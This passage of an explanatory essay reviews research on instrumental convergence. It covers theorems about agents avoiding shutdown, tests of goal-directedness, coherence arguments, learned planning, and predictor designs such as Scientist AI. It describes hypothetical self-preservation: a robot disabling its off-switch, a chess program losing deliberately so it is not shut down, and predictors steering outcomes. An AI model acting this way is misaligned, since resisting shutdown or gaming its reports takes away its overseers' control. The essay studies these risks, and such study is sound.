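2. Consider a goal in the set that makes shutdown optimal. Shutdown happens once, but the agent could return again and again to certain other states. If it is patient enough, shutdown can only win by having a higher reward than any of those states.
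3. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly, so carrying on becomes optimal.
4. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on.

So at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three states the agent can keep returning to, this minimum is again 3/4, and with 99 such states it is 99 per cent.

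Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. The agent learns a goal from a set of equally likely goals. There are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, and the agent is patient. The agent also can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

The result depends mainly on the assumption of equal likelihood, which means that training gives no information about how the agent will value new states, however closely they resemble old ones. The proof also assumes that the agent never visited the shutdown state in training, so the theorem as stated wouldn't apply if developers had shut the agent down many times and rewarded it for cooperating. Real systems do generalize from one situation to another, although not always in the intended way. The theorem shows that good behaviour in training can be compatible with many goals that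 favour avoiding shutdown later, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one of them.

### Where the convergence comes from

Some people who worry about AI argue that if a task is hard enough, most plans that would succeed at it are dangerous, whatever the machine is like. Turner has since argued against this, on the grounds that a prediction about what an AI system will do always depends on an assumption about how it selects plans.

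He points out that this claim differs from instrumental convergence because it starts with one hard goal and looks at the ways of achieving it. But both claims need a rule for choosing among the available options. The world determines which plans are possible and how much chance of success an agent must give up to be safe. Suppose the best dangerous plan has a 90 per cent chance of working and the best safe plan has an 80 per cent chance. A system that only maximizes its chance of success picks the dangerous plan, while one that rules out dangerous plans picks the safe one and gives up 10 percentage points. If no safe plan could work, the danger would lie in attempting the task.

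One commenter replied with an analogy from physics. Someone who slides shut the opening between two containers of gas will not trap nearly all the gas on one side. A good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles have nearly all of them on one side. The explanation is still good even though a device could in principle trap the gas on one side by tracking the particles and opening and closing the gap at the right moments. Similarly, if most programs that could achieve some extraordinary technical feat would also kill everyone, that might be a good first explanation of why a particular attempt went badly, even if a safer way of choosing programs is possible in principle.

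The commenter was unsure whether the analogy holds and thought it plausible that it doesn't. The analogy is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Turner's point settles the matter, because a safe selection method might exist and still be very hard to find. But physicists have good evidence that the positions of gas particles don't depend on what the person closing the gap wants. Developers choose training methods to get certain kinds of behaviour, so there is less reason to treat the resulting systems as random samples. People have to study those methods to find out whether they work well enough.

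### Agents with random desires

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what the agent would then be likely to do. He gives each "world", a complete way things might turn out, a number for how well it satisfies the agent. These numbers are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. The agent maximises expected utility.

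Gallow describes worlds in enough detail to include which act the agent chose. An agent might prefer getting rich by working to getting rich by stealing, so these count as two worlds even if the final bank balance is the same. He calls choices with outcomes this detailed "grand world" decisions, and thinks they are the right model for agents that act in the real world.

In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the acts are. For example, they are as likely to favour seizing a power station as leaving it alone.

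With more than two acts, the odds can differ, but each of n acts has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being the best, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. To be the best, an act has to beat each of its n − 1 rivals, and it has an even chance against any one of them. Beating some of them suggests that it is a strong option, which can only improve its chances against the rest. So an agent with random desires and three options has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing the one that gives it the least power, however useful power may seem.

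Gallow does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance, if the utilities of the worlds are drawn from the same bell curve. A gamble's expected utility is an average over several worlds, so it tends to be closer to the middle than the utility of a certain result. When there are at least three acts to choose from, the best is therefore more likely to be one that leaves less to chance. In Gallow's illustration, the act that leaves least to chance is best about 38 per cent of the time, and the one that leaves most to chance about 29 per cent. He doubts that this bias favours the means on Bostrom's list, since an agent that upgrades its own mind may find it harder to predict what it will do next.

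There is also a bias towards preserving desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. Keeping them gets it whichever of two worlds it now values more, while changing them gets it a third world, in which it has different desires and ends up with *a*. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two-thirds of the time.

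The same reasoning produces a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and taking one ends the game. If it cares only about which prize it gets, the first day's prize is the best only one time in ten, so it usually waits. For the same reason, the agent in front of the door avoids shutdown three-quarters of the time. If the door led to a single fixed end state, the probability would fall to a half. Gallow therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues about the door example.

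They disagree about what to call it. Gallow argues that wanting more choices is not the same as wanting power or even survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is likely to play. This bias is stronger in an agent that commits to a whole plan at the start than in one that reconsiders at each step. It is also unclear whether such an agent would want to get rid of people. They might threaten its future choices, but dealing with them also tends to create decisions, so a world without people could offer fewer.

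### When more power is always better

Tarsney's conclusions are more favourable to the thesis. His agents move through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events in which every path ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. They maximise expected utility and care only about the outcomes, not the route to them. He assumes much less than Gallow about the random goals. Any utility function must be as likely as its rearrangements, no region of possible utility functions can have zero probability, and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes.

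An agent's position in the tree gives it a certain set of lotteries, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. Tarsney asks how likely a random agent is to choose a position with more power over one with less, and defines three strengths of convergence:

- In weak convergence, the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position.
- In strict convergence, it is more likely to do so.
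- In absolute convergence, it does so with probability 1.

These have to hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions.

In the simplest sense, called inclusion, one position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Suppose one path lets the agent pick outcome A or B, and another lets it pick A, B or C. If C is its favourite, which happens a third of the time, it takes the second path. Otherwise the paths are equally good and it tosses a coin. Ignoring ties between outcomes, it takes the more powerful path with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Power as inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

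Power as interiority is more demanding, because the more powerful position must let the agent shift the probabilities of outcomes further in every direction. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 50 per cent chance, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. With more money or computing power, it could give any one of them an 80 per cent chance, leaving 10 per cent for each of the others. Any agent that isn't completely indifferent between the outcomes will prefer the second position, since it can get its favourite outcome more often, so convergence is absolute.

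Tarsney thinks these results give some support to the usual examples. If a living agent can choose to do nothing, and doing nothing leads to the same results as being dead, then by surviving it keeps every lottery it would have if it died. Free information works similarly, because the agent can always ignore it. All-purpose resources can extend its reach in every direction. He acknowledges that each example is idealised, since agents usually have to give something up to survive or to gain information and resources.

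The bigger limitation is that one real option rarely includes another, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also considers looser definitions that, like those of Turner and colleagues, allow relabelling. Three end states behind a door can then count as more power than one shutdown state, even though shutdown isn't among the three. Relabelled inclusion is only weakly convergent, while relabelled interiority is strictly convergent. But Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

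His proof compares two kinds of power. With three outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves a 50 per cent chance of each of the others. The other position lets it raise any one outcome to 60 per cent, with 20 per cent for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please might give two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome 1 and the other two 0. Their best expected utilities are:

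| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one to 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first agent mainly needs protection from one bad outcome, and the second needs a better chance of one good outcome. An observer can't predict the choice from how powerful each position is without also knowing which kind of agent is more common.

Absolute power is the exception because it makes every lottery available, including all those that any other position offers. Expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so power close to absolute is nearly as good. If a third position let the agent give any one outcome a 98 per cent chance and each of the others 1 per cent, the hard-to-please agent would get 0.98, a large improvement on 0.6. The easy-to-please agent would get 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it could already have, so it would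 decline the position.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Gallow's even odds and Tarsney's certainties are both correct because they describe different agents. The main difference is whether an outcome's value depends on how the agent reaches it. Tarsney assumes it doesn't, so adding options, or making them more reliable, can't make an agent worse off. Gallow treats the act as part of the outcome, so no position ever includes everything that another offers. Such an agent might prefer a 50 per cent chance of getting what it wants honestly to an 80 per cent chance of getting it by seizing a data centre.

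Gallow also assumes that the values of different worlds are independent, so he can calculate odds in cases that Tarsney has to leave open. In the comparison between ruling out an outcome and raising its chances, Tarsney's conditions allow nearly all agents to be easy to please or nearly all to be hard to please. Gallow's assumptions determine how common each kind is, but only by adding information about the agent's goals.

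The results also depend on what the modeller counts as a single choice. Gallow's even odds apply when an agent picks between two acts and has no later choices to make. Tarsney's positions are valuable because of what the agent can choose to do afterwards, and when Gallow allows for later choices, he also finds a bias towards having more of them.

For a real machine, the assumption about routes may matter most. If the machine's goal depends only on final results, extra power it can get without giving anything up can't hurt and may well help. That isn't guaranteed if the goal also depends on how the machine gets those results.

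## What makes a system goal-directed, and how that arises

The theorems about power assume an agent that already has goals, so to apply them to a real machine, someone has to decide whether it has goals. Researchers have proposed several tests, and it helps to try them on the same four things: a rock, a thermostat, an imaginary lookup table that plays perfect chess, and a planning program that works out the effects of its actions. The lookup table lists a best move for every possible position and plays that move without looking ahead.

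### Definitions based on prediction

Dennett (1971) gave an early and influential answer in *Intentional Systems*. He describes three ways an opponent could predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, the opponent traces electricity through the circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the opponent works through the program's instructions. From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the computer has certain information and wants to win, then predicts that it will make the most rational move. Even in 1971, the best programs were too complicated for their designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was an opponent's best hope.

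Dennett held that something is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict its behavior. He thought the question of whether the computer really has beliefs and desires was misplaced, because the answer doesn't change the predictions. The chess table qualifies by this standard, because nobody could read all of it but anyone who knows chess can expect it to play well. A rock doesn't qualify, because we can predict its behavior better using physics.

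Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description of a system. A "device" description lists how the system responds to each input, and an "agent" description names a goal that the system pursues. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

Probability of being an agent = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour according to the agent descriptions, averaged over possible goals, and D is its probability according to the device descriptions.

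They tested the formula on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, while an agent heads for a balloon and makes occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the formula favoured "device" by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the formula favoured "agent" by about 940 to one. The formula also favoured "agent" when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because even an inefficient route to a distant balloon is unlikely to happen by accident.

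Orseau and colleagues discuss a thermostat as a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "start heating if the temperature is too low" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a high level without searching ahead. Describing it by its goal is much shorter than describing it mechanically, which would take a long list of apparently arbitrary weights. This makes the network an agent, and the chess table is one for the same reason.

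### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that such a calculation considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

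Their example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7

A mouse that tries to go left has a 0.3 chance of getting the cheese. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, trying to go left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned about the change will do so. Kenton and colleagues use this adaptation to distinguish an agent that is trying to get cheese from an object that happens to move towards it.

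The thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But designers who had known about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Likewise, if the rules of chess changed so that the checkmated player won, the chess table would go on delivering checkmate. Kenton and colleagues say that most policies learned through reinforcement learning also fail the test on their own, because their weights no longer change after training. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

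A network with fixed weights can still pass if its input shows what has changed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that works as such a test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17 per cent of runs.

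The model's moves therefore depended heavily, but not entirely, on whether the key was useful. When the door was removed, 75 per cent of the model's mistaken moves went towards the key. On other maps, which had two equally short routes, it took the useless key in 67 per cent of runs. A planner optimising only for reaching the goal would have ignored the key.

### A score for goal-directedness

Goal-directedness can also be a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better an observer can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single choice, it works as follows:

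1. Pick a utility function U for the system, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Predict that the system will take each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility of the action). The number β stands for competence. If β is 0 the system acts at random, and if β is infinite it always takes the best action.
3. Choose the β that predicts the system's real behaviour best.
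4. Take the average logarithm of the probability this prediction gives to the action the system actually takes, and subtract the same figure for a random guess.

MEG = average of [log(predicted probability of the action) − log(1 / number of possible actions)]

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so, using natural logarithms:

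MEG = (0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The scores add up over several choices.

By this measure, a working thermostat can score 0.69 each time it chooses between on and off. The chess table can score more, because chess has more wrong moves to avoid. Playing the only winning move out of 30 legal moves scores log 30, or about 3.4, while playing one of 15 equally good moves out of 30 scores only 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small grid world, where scores for the intended goal fell as they made the task easier by enlarging the target.

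The tests give these results for the four examples:

| | Do goals help people predict it? | Is a goal the simpler description? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | MEG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No | 0 |
| Thermostat | Barely | About equal | Only if we include its designers | Up to 0.69 per choice |
| Chess table | Yes | Yes | Only if we include whatever produced it | High when few moves are good |
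| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it learns about the change | High when few actions are good |

The definitions differ most clearly on the chess table. Anyone playing against it can safely treat it as wanting to win. But Kenton and colleagues' test is the better one for working out what the table would do in a situation its maker never considered, and it comes closest to the kind of goal-directedness that instrumental convergence requires.

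### Whether goal-directedness is a real property

Some researchers doubt that any test could settle whether a system has goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the answer always depends on choices the observer makes, such as where the system ends and its surroundings begin. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having that as its goal, and even a rock can count as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer who wants to rule out such goals as meaningless needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

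Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse running to cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. They also think the formal measures work poorly when several agents respond to one another. For example, a mouse that sees a rival walk away from the cheese has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

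They doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect a goal to have the same signature in every network. But information can be easier to find in a network's activations, the values it computes while it runs, than in its raw weights. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map from their model's activations, including the approximate positions of the model and its goal.

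The dependence on an observer matters less once the observer has chosen a boundary and a set of variables. People can then test whether a given program would take another route if a particular road closed. The problem of detail is more serious for anyone worried about AI. "It wants to win at chess" and "it wants its win counter to go up" predict the same behaviour until the system gets access to the counter. Predicting past behaviour well is therefore not enough to justify trusting either description in a new situation. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their score, which can change when a system meets different situations.

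They also note that the score depends on what the observer measures. Nearly any fixed behaviour looks perfectly goal-directed if the supposed goal is to produce exactly that behaviour, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little. A low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong thing.

Newer proposals try to separate goals from ability. Everitt and colleagues (2025) estimate what a model can do, then measure how fully it uses that ability on a task. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system that keeps failing may lack ability rather than a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure both in an AI system. It notes that a popular measure of agency, the length of the tasks a system can complete, leaves both terms undefined.

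### What convergence needs besides a goal

A thermostat can get the highest possible score for its choices and still have no tendency to protect itself. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives two conditions that would lead an AI system to resist an off-switch:

- It knows that it is a computer with an off-switch, and that it is less likely to achieve its goals if someone uses the switch.
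- It can reason backwards from its goals to actions across many subjects, rather than within one.

Arbital illustrates the second condition with a bee and a beaver. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither could study the other's work and build a stronger dam out of honeycomb. A program that plans only within chess is limited in the same way. The first condition may require only a rough understanding. A system could have a reason to avoid being switched off long before it knew enough about computer security to prevent it.

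Omohundro's argument also requires a system to foresee the effects of changing its goals, and Bostrom's requires a goal that extends far enough into the future. Suppose an operator will switch off a delivery robot in an hour, and the robot could prevent this by spending five minutes disabling the switch. If its goal covers only deliveries in the next ten minutes, disabling the switch would use up half that time and gain it nothing. If its goal covers deliveries over the next 24 hours, the same five minutes would give it 23 more hours to make them.

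The properties that make a system goal-directed depend partly on how people build it. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a test that scores AI systems for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. It argues that designers influence all five through choices about memory, depth of planning and how freely a system can use tools. A developer who wants a system to pursue goals in a less organised way could therefore shorten its memory or require approval for its actions, though this might make it less useful.

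It can be hard to tell from behaviour whether a system values something for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices today can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. A robot that guards its battery every night may care only about the deliveries it makes later, but an observer who measures only the battery could conclude that the robot values the charge itself.

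### The coherence argument

Omohundro argues that self-improvement turns systems into maximisers of expected utility because inconsistent preferences waste resources. In his example, someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Memphis, this person drives to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis. If each drive costs 50 dollars, the person spends 150 dollars and gains nothing.

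The general argument is:

1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility can lose resources for nothing in return, by its own standards.
2. Competitors can exploit such an agent, and a capable agent can notice the problem for itself.
3. So competition and self-improvement will push agents towards maximising expected utility.

Omohundro thought that self-improvement would put more pressure on a system to remove its weaknesses than markets or evolution do. Competitors can exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but a machine examining its own design could look for all of them. He added that it would remove them if doing so did not take too many resources. A machine might therefore sensibly leave a flaw alone if nobody was ever likely to exploit it.

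The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the conclusion is too easy to satisfy, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises expected utility if every complete history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. Yet the robot has no reason to gather resources or to stop anyone from unplugging it when its twitches are due to end. Similarly, the driver would not be irrational if they valued the journey.

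A defender of the coherence argument can reply that it was about agents that care about results, such as where they end up or how much money they have. An agent that wants to be in a particular city and to save money does lose by driving in circles. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the agent has goals about results, which is much of what the argument was supposed to establish. A system with no such goals, such as a rock, also can't be exploited for money.

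Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the first step instead. Advocates often cite theorems as proof that agents must maximise expected utility or else accept needless losses. Thornley argues that no theorem proves this. The theorems usually assume much of what is in dispute, including that an agent can compare any two options.

Suppose an agent can't rank a week in Memphis against a week in New York, and adding 10 dollars to either one doesn't help it decide. It might swap Memphis plus 10 dollars for New York, then swap New York for Memphis without the money, losing 10 dollars for nothing. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It then keeps its 10 dollars without having to rank the two cities, so no single utility function describes its preferences.

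John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in 2023 that such an agent may still have a reason to complete its preferences. They picture it as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose an opportunity will arise that is equally likely to give one member 10 points and cost the other 1, or the reverse. If both members keep their vetoes, neither gains anything. If they agree in advance to accept whichever opportunity arises, each expects to gain:

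(0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 1) = 4.5

The agreement settles a trade-off that the agent had left open, and enough agreements like it would make the agent behave much more like a maximiser. This reasoning applies well to an agent that resembles a committee, can foresee its opportunities and can commit itself. It gives less reason to expect the same change in a system that merely lacks a preference and sees no benefit in forming one.

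The philosopher Adam Bales also concludes, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), that the need to avoid exploitation doesn't establish that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility. Tarsney is sceptical of the coherence argument too, even though his own theorems assume agents that maximise expected utility. The argument gives an agent that already pursues results a reason to do so more consistently, but it provides much weaker grounds for expecting a capable system to pursue results in the first place.

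### Planning that networks learn in training

A system might also become goal-directed because training rewards it for getting results. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) sets out this possibility and defines an "optimiser" as a system that searches possible plans or actions for those that score well on an internally represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

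Training searches for network weights that improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues argued that this search can sometimes produce a network that does its own search, which they called a mesa-optimiser. They compared this to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who plan for many other purposes. They expected mesa-optimisers to be more likely when a task varies so much that a fixed set of responses would be long and unreliable. A compact planning method could then handle many situations that did not appear in training.

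This was mostly speculation in 2019, but there is now more direct evidence. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can trap a box against a wall and make the puzzle impossible, so planning ahead helps. The network had no built-in planner or simulator of the game, but its three layers each ran three times before every move, which let it do more computation before acting.

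The researchers looked for plans with probes, which are simple programs for reading a particular piece of information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had five possible outputs: the four directions, or never. Together, the outputs formed a map of what the network was going to do, often many moves in advance.

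A probe might pick up information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also edited the activations to represent a different route. They could get the player to follow that route, even when it was longer. They also found that the network improved its plans as it computed, and that plans appeared during training at about the time the network began to benefit from extra computing time. Its planning method resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once.

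The study is good evidence that ordinary training can produce planning that nobody programmed. The network chose moves partly because of where they would lead, which a lookup table doesn't do. But its plans were about boxes and walls, and nothing in the puzzle represented the computer the network ran on.

Language models can plan about a much wider range of subjects. Arghal and colleagues used probes to read sequences of several planned moves from the activations of their grid-world model. The activations carried more information about the map and the longer route before the model reasoned in text, and more about the next move afterwards. At least in the main analysis, they didn't change these activations to see whether the model's behaviour would change too, so the evidence that the model was using those plans is weaker than in the Sokoban study.

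### Demand for autonomous systems

People may also build goal-directed systems deliberately. Tarsney thinks people will probably choose to make AI systems more agentic, though he finds it debatable whether every sufficiently capable AI must be an agent. A language model isn't particularly agentic on its own, but developers can connect it to software that gives it an objective, carries out its plans and reports the results. The combined system can then do work that companies would otherwise pay people to do.

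Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that society could get the benefits of advanced AI without building a general agent with long-term goals. He described a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. In drug design, for example, one service might suggest molecules, another might predict their side effects, and a third might plan the trials, while people decide what to pursue. Some services would develop and improve others, so AI could advance rapidly without any one system improving itself.

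Drexler's case is strong as an account of what is possible. Much useful work divides into limited tasks, and a translation program doesn't need goals that extend beyond the document it is translating. But customers may also want a system that can run a whole project. A service that manages a company's deliveries for a year, adapts to problems and avoids bothering the staff would need much of what makes a system an agent.

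A group of services could also pursue a goal that no single service has. Kenton and colleagues show how this can happen in a common reinforcement learning design. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, takes the action that the critic rates most highly. Together the two parts steer the world towards reward, though someone who studied only the critic might think it was just trying to make accurate predictions. The same could be true of services that pass plans to one another, so the safety of Drexler's approach depends partly on how people connect the services.

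### Whether more capable models are more coherent

If Omohundro was right, systems should become more consistent as they become more capable. Hägele and colleagues tested something close to this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave language models the same tasks repeatedly and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that a model repeats each time, as a system pursuing the wrong goal might. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

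Incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. The effect of size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove incoherence. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

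This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the measure is variance as a share of total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its incoherence is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25 per cent. A larger model has 0.05 of each, so its incoherence is 50 per cent. The larger model has a quarter of the total error and is more consistent from one attempt to the next, but it counts as more incoherent because its bias has fallen proportionally more than its variance.

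The grid-world experiments also suggest that difficulty makes a model's behaviour less consistent. On larger grids with more walls, Arghal and colleagues' model chose the best moves less often and varied its choices more. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which changes its appearance but not its difficulty, made no significant difference. A model can therefore pursue the same goal on every grid and still behave erratically when the route is hard to find. If later models find those routes easily, some of the inconsistency may disappear without any change in their goals.

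## Chess engines, predictors, imitators and agents with limited goals

People who doubt that instrumental convergence applies to real machines often cite ordinary chess engines, systems that only answer questions, systems that only imitate people, or agents with limited goals. Most of these designs lack something the arguments for instrumental convergence require, but a fairly ordinary design change could often add it.

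### Chess engines and chess robots

People close chess programs mid-game all the time, and no program resists. Responsible Intelligent Systems argues in a blog post that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside its search space, so it is "impossible by definition" for the program to pursue that goal outside the game, however much computing power it has.

A chess engine chooses its moves by looking ahead and scoring the board positions that could result. Having its computer switched off is not one of those positions, so the engine gives it no score and has no basis for choosing moves that would prevent it. A faster computer only lets the engine look further ahead in the game.

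Omohundro's robot needs a much broader model, which includes the robot itself, its power supply and the people around it. In his 2013 article, the robot forms beliefs about whether the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it. The post and Omohundro are both right, because they describe different machines.

The post argues that it begs the question to reply that somebody could widen the search space. On its account, people who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. But Omohundro was warning people about what they might build, and the drone is a good example. The post also expresses doubt that any machine could handle a search space as general as human thought, but the chess robot would need only a little information about cables and people.

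A chess program would not need a body to influence whether it is shut down. Suppose a program can only output chess moves, but its model includes its human opponent and its goal is to win as many games as possible. It predicts that the opponent will shut it down and go to bed if it wins this game, but will play five more games and lose them all if it loses. Losing now leads to five wins instead of one, so the program loses on purpose. An ordinary engine has the same moves available but would never do this, because its search stops at checkmate.

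To turn the engine into something like Omohundro's robot, a developer would have to give it a goal that extends beyond the current game and a world model that includes the machine and its operators. A language model has already learned a lot about plugs and operators from its training text, so a chess-playing agent built on one could start with much of that world model.

### Systems that only answer questions

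A predictor might have an excellent model of plugs and operators but no goal to use it for. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways of acting on the world) to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

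On one definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it gets one if its developers make it weight one category twice as heavily as another.

One part of Scientist AI would generate theories that might explain its data, favouring short ones that fit the data well. Another part would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Given the data and the starting assumptions, each question would have a single correct probability, so the system would have no freedom to choose an answer for the effects that answer would have. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next. The full system doesn't exist yet. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as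 under way at LawZero, a research organisation.

A prediction can still influence the thing it predicts, so two different answers can each be correct once given. Suppose people ask a trusted predictor how likely a bank is to fail this month. If it answers 5 per cent, customers leave their money in the bank, which then has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If it answers 99 per cent, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent.

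Now suppose the developers keep whichever version of the predictor turns out to be most accurate in use. They measure error as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't. When the prediction p is also the true probability, the expected error is p × (1 − p):

Answering 5 per cent: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

Answering 99 per cent: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

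The second answer has about a fifth of the expected error, so the developers would unintentionally favour predictors that ruin the bank. Bengio and colleagues point out more generally that a system maximising its long-term accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent this with "consequence-invariant" training. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody rewards it or selects among versions of it based on what happens after it answers. It may still predict the effects of its own answers. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking it what the chance of failure would be for each answer it could give, such as 5 per cent or 99 per cent. A separate rule would then choose among the answers that would be correct if given, for example by taking the one furthest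 from certainty, which in the bank's case is 5 per cent.

Developers could also ask the system what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. But Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting the system to evaluate such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem. If a hypothetical situation has zero probability because it contradicts what the system has learned, probabilities that depend on that situation are undefined, and training allows any answer.

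A predictor might also acquire a hidden goal by accident. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives an upper limit on this risk:

Probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If possible predictors are grouped by the size of their training error, R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

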